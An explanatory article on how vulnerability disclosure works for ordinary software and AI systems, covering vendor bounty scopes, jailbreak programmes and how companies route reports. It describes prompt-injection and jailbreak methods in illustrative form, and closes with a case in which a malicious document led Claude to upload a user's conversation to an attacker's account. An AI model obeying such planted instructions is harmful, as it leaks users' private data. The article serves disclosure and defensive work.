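# Vulnerability disclosure for AI systems: who handles a report, how its impact is judged, and when it may be published

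## How does vulnerability disclosure work for ordinary software?

Vulnerability disclosure is the process of reporting a security weakness in a product to the people who can fix it, and eventually to the public. In its usual modern form, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the weakness privately, the maker of the product prepares a fix, and the two publish at an agreed time. Software companies have worked roughly this way for decades, though with many disputes. AI companies have borrowed the process and its vocabulary, and many of their problems with it arise because it relies on assumptions that are true of ordinary programs but only partly true of AI models.

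The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), its staff reduce disclosure to two questions: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what and when? Everyone who knows of the vulnerability keeps asking these questions until they have nothing more to do and nobody else to tell.

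### One bug, from discovery to credit

In a hypothetical case, a small firm sells an appointment program that dental clinics run on their own servers. A security researcher books a check-up and notices that the web address of her confirmation page ends in 20417. If the program doesn't check who is requesting the page, changing the number to 20416 would show her another patient's name, phone number and reason for the visit.

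CERT/CC advises finders to test only on equipment they have permission to use, preferably with fake data, and warns that opening real health records can have legal consequences. So instead of testing on the clinic's system, she installs a trial copy at home and fills it with made-up patients. When she changes the number, the wrong patient's record appears.

She could now keep quiet, publish at once, write to the firm (the "vendor"), or write to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports on. She writes to the vendor, because keeping quiet would leave the flaw open for the next person who notices it, and publishing at once would let attackers use it before a fix exists. A useful report gives the exact version, how she found the problem, steps or code that demonstrate it (a "proof of concept"), what an attacker could gain, and any date on which she plans to publish. The vendor acknowledges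 her report within a few days. If it hadn't replied after about two weeks, she would have had good reason to go to a coordinator, by CERT/CC's rule of thumb.

The firm first triages the report, sorting it by scope, validity and urgency. A developer then tries to replicate the problem by following her steps on a test machine. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of extracts from the guide, gives the reason for this step: "just because it was reported doesn't make it true." Here the check takes ten minutes, and the wrong patient appears every time, on every copy of that version.

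Next the firm rates the bug's severity based on how much harm it could do and how easily someone could exploit it. Many vendors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that converts answers about the ease of an attack and its consequences into a score from 0 to 10. The score helps a team rank its work, but analysts need to know the formula's weaknesses well enough to override its score.

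The developer makes the server confirm that the person making the request owns the appointment, and the researcher tries the new version before its release. The quickest repair would be to replace the guessable number with a long random one. That would defeat the researcher's demonstration, but the ownership check would still be missing. CERT/CC warns vendors against repairing only the proof of concept in this way.

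The firm and the researcher then exchange drafts of their public notices and agree on a publication date. On that date, the firm releases the update with an advisory describing the flaw, the affected versions and what users should do. The firm thanks the researcher by name in the advisory, and she publishes her own account at the same time.

Patients are no safer until their clinic installs the update, and a clinic may want to test it first or wait for a quiet weekend. Vendors therefore need to describe security fixes openly, because few people hurry to install an update when they don't know what it is for.

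The embargo is the period between the report and the agreed publication date. It is meant to keep attackers from learning about the bug while defenders can't yet do anything about it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists two ways an embargo can fail. Someone else may find the bug independently, or the information may leak, which becomes more likely with every additional party and week. If attackers are already exploiting the bug, that is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

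### The number on the advisory

Most advisories carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. CVE-2023-29374, for instance, identifies a vulnerability that let attackers run their own code through a language model. The CVE catalogue holds one record for each vulnerability so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue, as the CVE Program's *About CVE* explains. Without the identifier, a clinic's technician could not easily tell whether the researcher's blog post, the vendor's advisory and an alert from a scanning tool described the same bug.

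By its 25th anniversary, the CVE Program had over 400 partner organisations in 40 countries with the authority to assign CVE numbers. Many of them are vendors that number bugs in their own products. If a vendor lacks that authority, the finder can request a number from the programme. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US government, then adds details such as a severity score.

A CVE number does not mean that a bug is dangerous. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November. A separate tally counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI tools. The firm estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the entries, a share that has held steady, so triage matters more as the number of entries grows.

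### What each party wants, and what it risks

The researcher wants the bug fixed and usually wants credit for finding it. Her main risk is a legal threat. In the survey *Under Pressure* (2026), 69% of the security researchers and journalists who responded said that someone had threatened them or their employer with legal action. Such threats do happen, though the true share may well be lower, because people who have experienced one have more reason to answer the survey.

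Vendors want time to fix a vulnerability, and they want to avoid embarrassment. Some try to get both by discouraging reports, which tends to backfire. Researchers talk to each other, and CERT/CC points out in *Disclosure Timing* that a vendor known for stonewalling may learn about its next vulnerability only when the public does. CERT/CC also thinks vendors are wrong to worry about how many vulnerabilities are published in their products, because a low count may just mean that the vendor threatens researchers or that the product has too few users for anyone to have looked. A consistent, timely response is better evidence of quality.

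The clinics are "deployers", organisations that run the product but did not write it. They want early warning and clear instructions, because updating late risks a break-in and updating carelessly could break the booking system. They often hear of the problem only on publication day, at the same time as attackers. The patients have the least say, although it is their data that is at stake. They cannot install the update, and most will never learn that there was a bug.

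A coordinator checks a report, finds the affected vendors, relays messages and sets a publication date when the reporter and vendors cannot agree. Its usefulness depends on both sides trusting it. It may decline a valid case for lack of time. Each party it brings in adds to the risk of a leak, and a date that suits one vendor may leave another's customers exposed.

Many vendors try to settle these conflicts beforehand by publishing their rules. A disclosure programme is a published channel for reports, with terms attached but no payment. A bug bounty also pays for valid reports. Good terms for either include a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. *Engaging Security Researchers*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that CISA requires federal agencies to publish a disclosure policy and make this promise. Bounties can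 have a drawback, though, because most programmes still let the company decide whether a finding ever becomes public, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a guide from the disclosure project disclose.io.

### How the compromise came about

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, knocked out large parts of the early internet. Most of the network's users knew one another, and the computer scientist William Scherlis described the worm to Communications of the ACM as the moment "when scale overtook trust". The people trying to stop it worked separately, duplicated each other's work and circulated conflicting fixes, according to the history published by FIRST, an association of incident response teams. As a result, CERT/CC opened at Carnegie Mellon on 14 November.

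Even with a central desk for reports, vendors and researchers disagreed about publication. Many vendors preferred to say nothing. Researchers whose reports had gone unanswered began posting everything they knew on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with working attack code, a practice they called full disclosure. They argued that only publicity made vendors act, that users had a right to know what they were running, and that other people could not confirm a finding without the details. In ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, Elias Levy of SecurityFocus said that full disclosure had gone from an extreme position to the accepted one in ten years. Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes an opposing campaign, Anti.security.is, whose members argued that each posted exploit armed unskilled attackers and that security companies profited from the resulting fear.

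Levy was commenting on a report about a change at CERT/CC. In its 2000 policy, CERT/CC undertook to publish the vulnerabilities people sent it but refused to distribute exploits. Under its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, though it may move the date for active attacks or unusually hard repairs. CERT/CC defends the deadline by arguing that without a dependable route to publication, finders feel they have no choice but to go public themselves to make the vendor act. It also avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure", because vendors call early publication "irresponsible" and finders say the same of slow repairs.

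Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for bugs in widely used software, later settled on giving developers 90 days to fix a bug and users another 30 to install the fix, and much of the industry followed. This policy assumed that attackers were fairly slow, and Project Zero abandoned it in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have made it more likely that several people will find the same bug, and that attackers can now work out an attack from a patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy.

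### The words, and two kinds of attack peculiar to AI

The clinic bug was plainly a vulnerability, but that word fits some AI misbehaviour less well, so people in the field have adopted the broader term "flaw". A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not anybody means harm. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy breach has already happened. If the dental firm added an AI assistant that sometimes misstated the dose of a painkiller, that would be a hazard, even with no attacker involved. If a patient then took the wrong dose, that would be an incident.

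Definitions of these terms vary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words and distinguishes them only by who uses them: safety engineers use the first and security professionals the second. CERT/CC counts even an attempted breach as an incident. Figures from two reporting schemes may therefore not be comparable if their definitions differ.

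Prompt injection is one of two sorts of attack that come up constantly in reports about AI. An attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. Suppose the dental firm's assistant summarises patients' booking notes for the receptionist, and one patient writes in the notes field that any summary must end with the word "pineapple". The receptionist then gets a summary ending in "pineapple". This works because the model receives the notes and the firm's own instructions as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If the assistant can send email, a malicious instruction planted in the same way could make it leak the appointment book.

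A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the person attempting it is usually the user. For example, if the firm has told its assistant never to write verse, the assistant might refuse to write a limerick about molars but produce one when asked to complete a scene in which a dentist recites it. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

### Three assumptions that AI strains

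The clinic case went smoothly partly because the developer could reproduce the bug by typing the number. A language model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, and one bad answer may be within the expected error rate. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) compare this to a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly worthless but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is useful. They also point out that most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version they are using. Once the developer changes the model, an outsider may be unable to show that the problem existed.

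The bug also had a patch, a single added check that closed the hole on every server that installed it. No missing line of code explains why the limerick got through. Blocking the request about the play would fix only the demonstration, which CERT/CC tells vendors not to do. The remedies that Cattell and colleagues list are larger and less certain: retraining the model, changing its architecture, or redefining what it is for.

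Disclosure for ordinary software also assumed that a bug belonged to one identifiable vendor. That assumption failed when CERT/CC published a note on machine learning classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. It warned that inputs could be crafted to make any of them misclassify. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify, because the inventors of the method had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it. The problem is more common with language models, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models. Longpre and colleagues found that companies receiving such reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to fill in a different form for each company.

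## Which flaws in AI systems do companies agree to receive?

Every disclosure programme or bug bounty has a scope, a list of the products and kinds of flaw that the company agrees to consider. Companies disagree about which AI flaws belong on that list, so a finder who reports the same flaw to several companies may learn that some of them do not want the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the first systematic comparison of these policies and covers 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for vulnerability reports of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI in their rules.

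### The 264 vendors

The researchers drew their sample from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine AI categories that include model developers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website or sell advice about AI. For each vendor, they searched for a policy in security.txt files (a standard place for a website's security contact), on bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and through search engines. They then checked the vendor's own site.

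The study found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, not even an email address. It may have missed a few, but someone with a bug to report would probably miss them too. About a quarter of these vendors had published a statement about their security. Of all vendors in the sample, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 21 vendors gave only a contact address.

Piao and colleagues collected 168 policies and sorted the text under 15 headings, such as scope, response times and safe harbour. They found AI terms in the policies of 48 vendors and split the relevant passages into 422 pieces. Two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 pieces and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82). One of them then coded the rest. The team also traced policy changes through archived copies and platform change logs up to August 2025.

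Model developers were the most forthcoming. Some 48% mentioned AI in their policies, and only 8% had no reporting channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, perhaps because those products are harder for outsiders to reach and attack. Across the whole sample, another 24% of vendors listed only conventional bugs, and 22% had policies with too little detail to show what they would accept.

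The researchers grouped the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) tell finders what to do with AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or attack types to their ordinary lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, OpenAI among them at the time, kept AI issues out of the bounty but offered another way to report them, without payment.
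- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) have a channel but do not mention AI in their policies.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) either have no channel or refuse AI reports.

The label "restrictive" is misleading because 96 of the 103 companies it covers have no policy at all, and only seven refused AI reports outright. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because 46 proactive vendors and seven refusals make 53 companies that mention AI, not 48.

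Vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Forty-nine of these vendors take reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added AI categories to their submission forms. A finder can select prompt injection on the form without knowing whether the vendor will look at the report.

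### What else is in the policies

Vendors whose policies mention AI also tend to cover more in the rest of the policy. About 65% of them commit to a response time, compared with 31% of vendors whose policies leave AI out. Similarly, 73% set rules of engagement, which tell researchers how they may test, compared with 39% of the other vendors. The gap is widest for safe harbour, at 67% and 18%.

Piao and colleagues think that companies with more developed policies were more likely to address AI, so the difference between the groups does not show that writing about AI makes a company treat researchers better. The comparison group also includes vendors whose whole policy is an address and a few lines of text, which lowers its averages. The difference still matters to someone reporting an AI flaw, because a company that has not mentioned AI has usually not promised to refrain from legal action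 against testers either.

### Data leaks are in, jailbreaks are mostly out

The researchers found 140 places where a vendor listed a specific AI flaw as in or out of scope. The main flaws are below. Model extraction means copying a model or its secrets, often by studying its answers. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a model misjudge it. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

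| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial example | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

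The percentages are less reliable than they look. The figure for hallucination is based on seven policies and would have doubled if one more of those vendors had accepted such reports. The 100% for data access is based on nine. Each percentage also leaves out vendors that said nothing about the flaw, and a company may be more likely to write about jailbreaks when it wants people to stop reporting them. The order of the rows is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

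Flaws that let one customer read another's files rank high because the company's security team already knows that this is a breach, who has suffered it and how to check. The harm to the customer is the same whether the intruder used a guessable web address or a chatbot prompt. Reports of model extraction also rank high, probably because the vendor is the victim. Google said it accepted them because a model's architecture and weights are sensitive intellectual property.

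An ordinary jailbreak has no obvious victim. Google justified rejecting jailbreak reports by saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. This is a good reason to reject a report that a dental assistant chatbot can be made to write a limerick, but a much weaker one when a jailbreak helps someone make a biological weapon, because the weapon would harm people outside the session. Several companies now treat such jailbreaks separately.

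### Why vendors turn reports away

Of the vendors that explained their exclusions, eight said the excluded flaws had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four accepted the risk as low, and two said no patch was possible.

A company can reasonably call behaviour expected when it has told users about it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which it edits files without asking first, and other software on the machine may then run one of those files. Under its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic does not count this as a vulnerability and holds the user who switched the mode on responsible. It does accept reports of ways to bypass the prompt that asks permission to run a command, although it warns that many will be duplicates while it works on a broader repair. Users whose prompt is bypassed did not choose to give up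 that safeguard. A company has a weaker case for calling behaviour expected when its customers would be surprised to learn about it.

When a company requires demonstrable impact, the finder has to prove it. Asana, which makes project management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact", and Amazon treats hallucinations as a matter of responsible use, with nothing for its security team to verify. This requirement excludes many reports that show only a rude chatbot reply. It also excludes flaws whose harm is real but spread thinly over many users, because no single finder can show it.

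Poor reproducibility and the lack of a patch differ from the other reasons because a flaw can have either problem and still be dangerous. Meta excludes some reports because the behaviour "cannot consistently be reproduced", but an attack that works one time in ten is still useful to an attacker who can send it to a thousand people. In July 2024, the rules of OpenAI's security bounty stated that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Piao and colleagues conclude from statements like this that vendors are selling products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly.

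Vendors have a reasonable argument for excluding model issues from bounties. A bounty pays for a finding that leads to a repair, and almost anyone can get a model to say something it shouldn't. OpenAI printed "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." both above and below its 2024 list of excluded model issues, presumably because many people had overlooked the list. But a company that cannot afford to pay for every such report can still read them. OpenAI asked for them on a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model.

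### Policies, incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with publicly reported AI incidents. They took 1,130 cases up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends heavily on news stories, and kept about 320 that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of these, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. OpenAI, which appeared most often in the misinformation cases, had ruled the subject strictly out of scope.

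Academic security research has a similar focus to the policies. In the 260 papers that the team collected from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, more than half of the work concerned technical attacks on models, such as extraction and data poisoning.

This mismatch is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Journalists will hear about a chatbot that insults someone sooner than about a data leak that a company fixes quietly, so the database must undercount the flaws that bounties are best at catching. A security team is also not obviously the right recipient for reports of every false statement a chatbot makes.

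The policies also came late. The earliest change to mention AI was an exclusion that Tripadvisor added in December 2018. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay appears shorter for attacks on language models, though part of the evidence is odd. The study dates a note from Asana about accepting prompt injection to 2020 (March in one passage, June in another), but places the first wide discussion of the attack after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. About 70% of the AI entries in its policy data date from 2023 and 2024. Vendors may have handled the problem earlier, either internally or under their general rules, so late entries do not prove that they were ignoring it.

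### What the main programmes cover now

The study's snapshot ended in August 2025, and OpenAI has changed its arrangements since. Its security bounty had long excluded anything about the content of prompts and responses unless the finder could show a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of a service. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers three main areas:

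- Agents, meaning products that act on a user's behalf. The central case is a prompt injection that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it do harm or leak private information (at least half the time, under a rule on reproducibility). Other harmful actions by an agent count if the harm is plausible and material.
- OpenAI's own secrets, such as model output that reveals proprietary information about how the model reasons.
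- The integrity of accounts, such as ways to evade a ban or get past controls on automated use. If a flaw gives users access to data or features beyond their permissions, it belongs in the security bounty instead.

Staff from both programmes triage the reports and can move them between the two. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the products covered include the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services.

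The Safety Bug Bounty still excludes jailbreaks, such as getting the model to use rude language or to give information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take a discrete step to fix them. The old objection about patches can therefore still decide these individual cases, but it no longer rules out reports of agent hijacking.

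OpenAI accepts some jailbreaks through private programmes. In July 2026 it turned a temporary bounty for jailbreaks on biological risks into an ongoing one, open to applicants it selects (OpenAI, 2026). It wants universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed set of biosafety challenges, first in GPT-5.6 and then in later frontier models. OpenAI changed its security bounty again in November, but *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports changes only to the payouts.

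Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. Its public bounty covers infrastructure and code. The policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email to a separate address, with enough detail to replicate the problem. The company used to run an unpaid disclosure programme alongside the bounty, but has closed it to new reports and now directs everyone to the bounty.

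Anthropic handles jailbreaks through a separate invitation-only programme, which replaced an earlier one in May 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Participants try to get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of automated filters. Under the rules in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a jailbreak counts only if it works across a set of harmful biology questions that the company gives participants and produces detailed answers. People without an invitation can report a universal jailbreak of this kind through an open form, described in *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

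Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore both made their standing exception for jailbreaks in biology. Someone who finds an equally general jailbreak for another subject, such as breaking into computer networks, does not qualify for either biology programme. They can report it to Anthropic's email address, while OpenAI may or may not be running a private campaign on that subject.

In 2025, Google's security programme already accepted reports of attacks that steal a model but rejected ordinary jailbreaks. Google also ran a dedicated Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program for abuse risks. It explained that such risks "are often inherent to product features", and Piao and colleagues took their paper's title from that phrase.

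In 2025, Tripadvisor's policy still excluded reports of any attack on its AI systems. Under that wording, the company would not accept a report that a planted hotel review had made its AI reveal a traveller's bookings, although the same leak through an ordinary web page would be a standard security report. The bank Nubank also excluded reports about applications built on language models, but described the exclusion as temporary.

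### Broken security or broken promises?

These differences reflect a dispute about whether AI flaws need their own rules. One view is that existing security rules are enough. Security teams have long asked whether an attack breaks confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means whether someone can read what they shouldn't, change what they shouldn't, or stop a system from working. On this view, if an attack does one of these things, the vendor should fix the flaw, whether the attacker used a database command or an English sentence. The scope figures fit this quite well. Vendors accepted 91% of AI flaws when they described them by the security goal at stake, and far fewer when they described them as jailbreaks or bad output. The evidence against this view is that Google and Microsoft, which handle some of the largest numbers of reports, have written special rules for AI.

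Cattell and colleagues argue that the security test excludes too many flaws. Many of the best-known complaints about AI, such as facial analysis that works badly for people with darker skin, involve no attacker or break-in. They propose a parallel process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

The process starts with a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Under "intent", the vendor would add a purpose and measurable promises to the card. For instance, the maker of a malware detector might promise to flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand. Under "scope", the vendor would list the known problems that it cannot or will not solve within the next year.

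A finder then submits a set of inputs with the model's outputs, and argues that they break promises made in the card. The vendor first checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the card covers it. It may object that the samples are unrepresentative. If the vendor rejects the report for any reason, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the finder. Once a report succeeds, the system keeps the samples and runs them again on later versions, because retraining can bring back a flaw that had gone away.

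The panel is the most important part. When a model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor may be the only party able to establish how often a behaviour occurs, and it has a reason to understate the frequency. Cattell and colleagues don't think the vendor should have the final word.

Both approaches can be tried on the dental firm's AI assistant, starting with the planted booking note that makes it email the appointment book to an outsider. Under the security test, a report of this flaw is easy to accept as valid because private data has reached someone who shouldn't have it. The report would also fit the first category of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty if the assistant were one of OpenAI's.

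Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the answer depends on whose card the finder uses. A developer may release a bare model with a card that puts prompt injection out of scope, which Cattell and colleagues give as an example of a proper exclusion. A report of prompt injection in that model would fail, but one against the dental firm's complete system should succeed, because a product with access to patients' email needs protection that a bare model does not. This result is sensible, but a carelessly written card could have produced the wrong one. Microsoft's bounty produced much the same result more directly, with a single rule that excluded prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information.

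Suppose the assistant also chooses which patients to call when an early appointment comes free, and it picks patients with English-sounding names more often than others with the same complaint. Nobody has broken in, the records are private and accurate, and the system is running. A security team applying its usual test would close the report, and would be right to by its own standard, even though some patients would still wait longer because of the bias.

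Under the flaw process, a finder can report a bias by submitting pairs of invented patients who differ only in name, along with the assistant's choices. The firm can reply that she tried 500 pairs and sent in the worst 20, and the panel can then ask for the firm's own records and decide. The security test offers no comparable way to show bias, since one sample never proves it and a finder outside the company seldom has the other samples.

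It only works, however, if the vendor has promised to treat patients equally. Vendors write their own model cards, and the less a vendor promises, the fewer problems count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues try to limit this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a widespread use of a general-purpose model into scope even if the vendor never listed it. They don't say how widespread the use must be, or why a vendor would submit to a panel that can overrule it, beyond the hope that it would rather hear about problems early. They planned a trial at the DEF CON security conference in 2024, with model cards, statistical reports and independent judges, but a vendor that volunteers has already agreed to independent judging, which other vendors are likely to resist.

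The security test is the better guide to what a bounty should pay for, because it gives quick answers that both sides can check, but it is a poor guide to which reports a company should be willing to receive. Piao and colleagues take a similar position. They do not argue that toxicity, discrimination and misinformation belong in bug bounties, but they want vendors to provide a dedicated way to report these problems and to track the trends. At least one company, the travel search firm Skyscanner, goes further by including testing for AI bias in its disclosure programme and giving finders a sample query to start with.

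## Who inside a company handles a report?

At the dental software firm, one developer could confirm the bug and fix it. A large AI company divides that work among departments that judge a report by different standards. If a chatbot reveals a stranger's address, the security team, the people who train the model, the people who built the product and the privacy lawyers each have some reason to handle the case, but each can reasonably think it belongs to someone else.

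### From the inbox to the decision

Intake staff see the report first. They decide who should get it next and whether it is in scope, which Piao and colleagues found depends heavily on the company. They rely on the finder to supply the product, the date, the exact prompts and the complete output. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* sets out a basic routine of giving the report a reference number, thanking the finder, and passing the report to whoever is responsible for the affected product. Under its sample policy, the company promises a reply within five working days and aims to triage the report within ten. Those targets are getting harder to meet. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record complaints about duplicates, false positives and hallucinated reports, though some participants also found that AI had improved the drafting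 of reports.

The security response team handles reports of what looks like an attack. It tries to replicate the behaviour and decides whether an attacker could exploit it. It usually also manages the case and corresponds with the finder until the case is closed. The team needs the original report from intake, because a summary such as "chatbot leaked data" leaves out the wording that made the attack work.

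A safety or misuse team handles reports in which the danger is what the model tells its own user, as with most jailbreaks. The team decides whether the output would help someone do harm. A security engineer can see that a model has described how to make a nerve agent, but probably can't tell whether the description would work. The safety team therefore needs the full prompts and outputs from whoever passes on the report, and often needs a chemist or biologist to read them.

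Neither team can usually make the repair. Model engineers can retrain the model or adjust the filters around it, while product engineers can remove a tool, limit which websites it may contact, or make it ask for permission. The engineers decide which change is feasible and how soon it can be made, and they need a repeatable test case from the investigators. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends deciding in advance who may put new model weights into production.

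Sometimes the engineers who can fix the problem work for another company. The Coalition makes model developers and hosts responsible for the model's robustness and standard guardrails. Businesses that build on the model are responsible for their own prompts and filters and for monitoring incidents. The dental firm could stop its assistant from emailing strangers but could not retrain the underlying model.

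Privacy and legal staff decide whether personal data has reached someone who shouldn't have it, and whom the company must tell. Engineers need to tell them whose data leaked and when, which is possible only if the company has kept records. Keeping records also reduces privacy. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with its model Claude Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and it concedes that the change has real downsides with customers.

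Communications staff decide how to explain the problem to customers and the press, using facts that the engineers have confirmed and the lawyers have cleared. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, communications staff write the statements, the legal team is accountable for them, and the AI engineers are only kept informed. That seems unwise for AI flaws, because someone who has tested the repair should check any announcement that the company has fixed a jailbreak.

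Finally, someone has to settle the severity, decide whether to switch off a feature, and approve the release of the fix and the finding. This person needs the other teams' conclusions, including their disagreements. The Coalition gives an "incident commander" the final say on declaring an incident and taking a model offline. But a report of a flaw is not yet an incident, so a company also needs someone to make decisions before anyone declares one. According to The Stack, the UK's voluntary Software Code of Practice makes a "Senior Responsible Owner" at each vendor responsible for ensuring the company follows the code's principles, but a senior executive may be the wrong person to handle urgent decisions at night.

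Whoever rates a finding's severity may be tempted to understate it, since a high rating means work and embarrassment. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks allows reviewers to raise the calculated rating but not lower it.

### How companies divide the work

OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams can pass reports to each other, so a report submitted through the wrong form should still be reviewed, with some delay, as long as the second team accepts the transfer.

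In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was creating a team to monitor its key jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. US export controls had just forced it to suspend Claude Fable 5 after the government learned of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic promised to start on preliminary countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, and to notify government counterparts of significant jailbreaks. Responding this quickly also requires a decision-maker and an engineer on call, because night staff who can read a report but cannot confirm its severity would not speed up the response much.

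Microsoft and Google rely on central teams. The Microsoft Security Response Center takes reports about products across the company and works with the engineers responsible for each one. Google's security staff receive reports through a single site, Bug Hunters. A central team gives finders one place to write to and sees patterns across products, but its staff are further from the people who train the models.

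Google directs jailbreak reports to the feedback tools inside its products. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying two of these tools. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which produced no acknowledgement and no way to follow the report. The other was a form for unlawful content, with a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither had room to explain how a jailbreak worked. These tools may be adequate for a complaint about one bad answer, but a universal jailbreak can produce thousands, and the engineers need to know how it works.

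Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, runs an outside counterpart to these teams, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). It started work in August 2023, mainly to deal with vulnerabilities in AI systems that matter to defence and national security organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, AISIRT combines machine learning practitioners with network engineers, system administrators and threat researchers, under a lead who can explain technical findings to the people affected. The team learned early that the complexity of AI systems makes triage and diagnosis harder. Its leader, Lauren McIlvenny, estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of its structure would have to change.

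AISIRT and CERT/CC now review reports submitted through the FLARE-AI form and arrange disclosure with the affected companies when they see a need, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can examine a flaw and press for a fix, but they can't change a company's model, so someone inside the company still has to handle the report.

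### One leak, three possible owners

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a malicious document could make Claude steal its user's files. The document contained instructions for Claude to save the user's last conversation and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude ran code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited network access, but the sandbox could reach Anthropic's servers, so the upload went through.

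Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on 25 October. According to *Claude Pirate*, his own account on Embrace The Red, the ticket was closed an hour later as out of scope, on the grounds that it was a model safety issue. He published, and by 30 October Anthropic had told him that such leaks were in scope after all and that closing the ticket had been a mistake in its process. SecurityWeek reported the same sequence.

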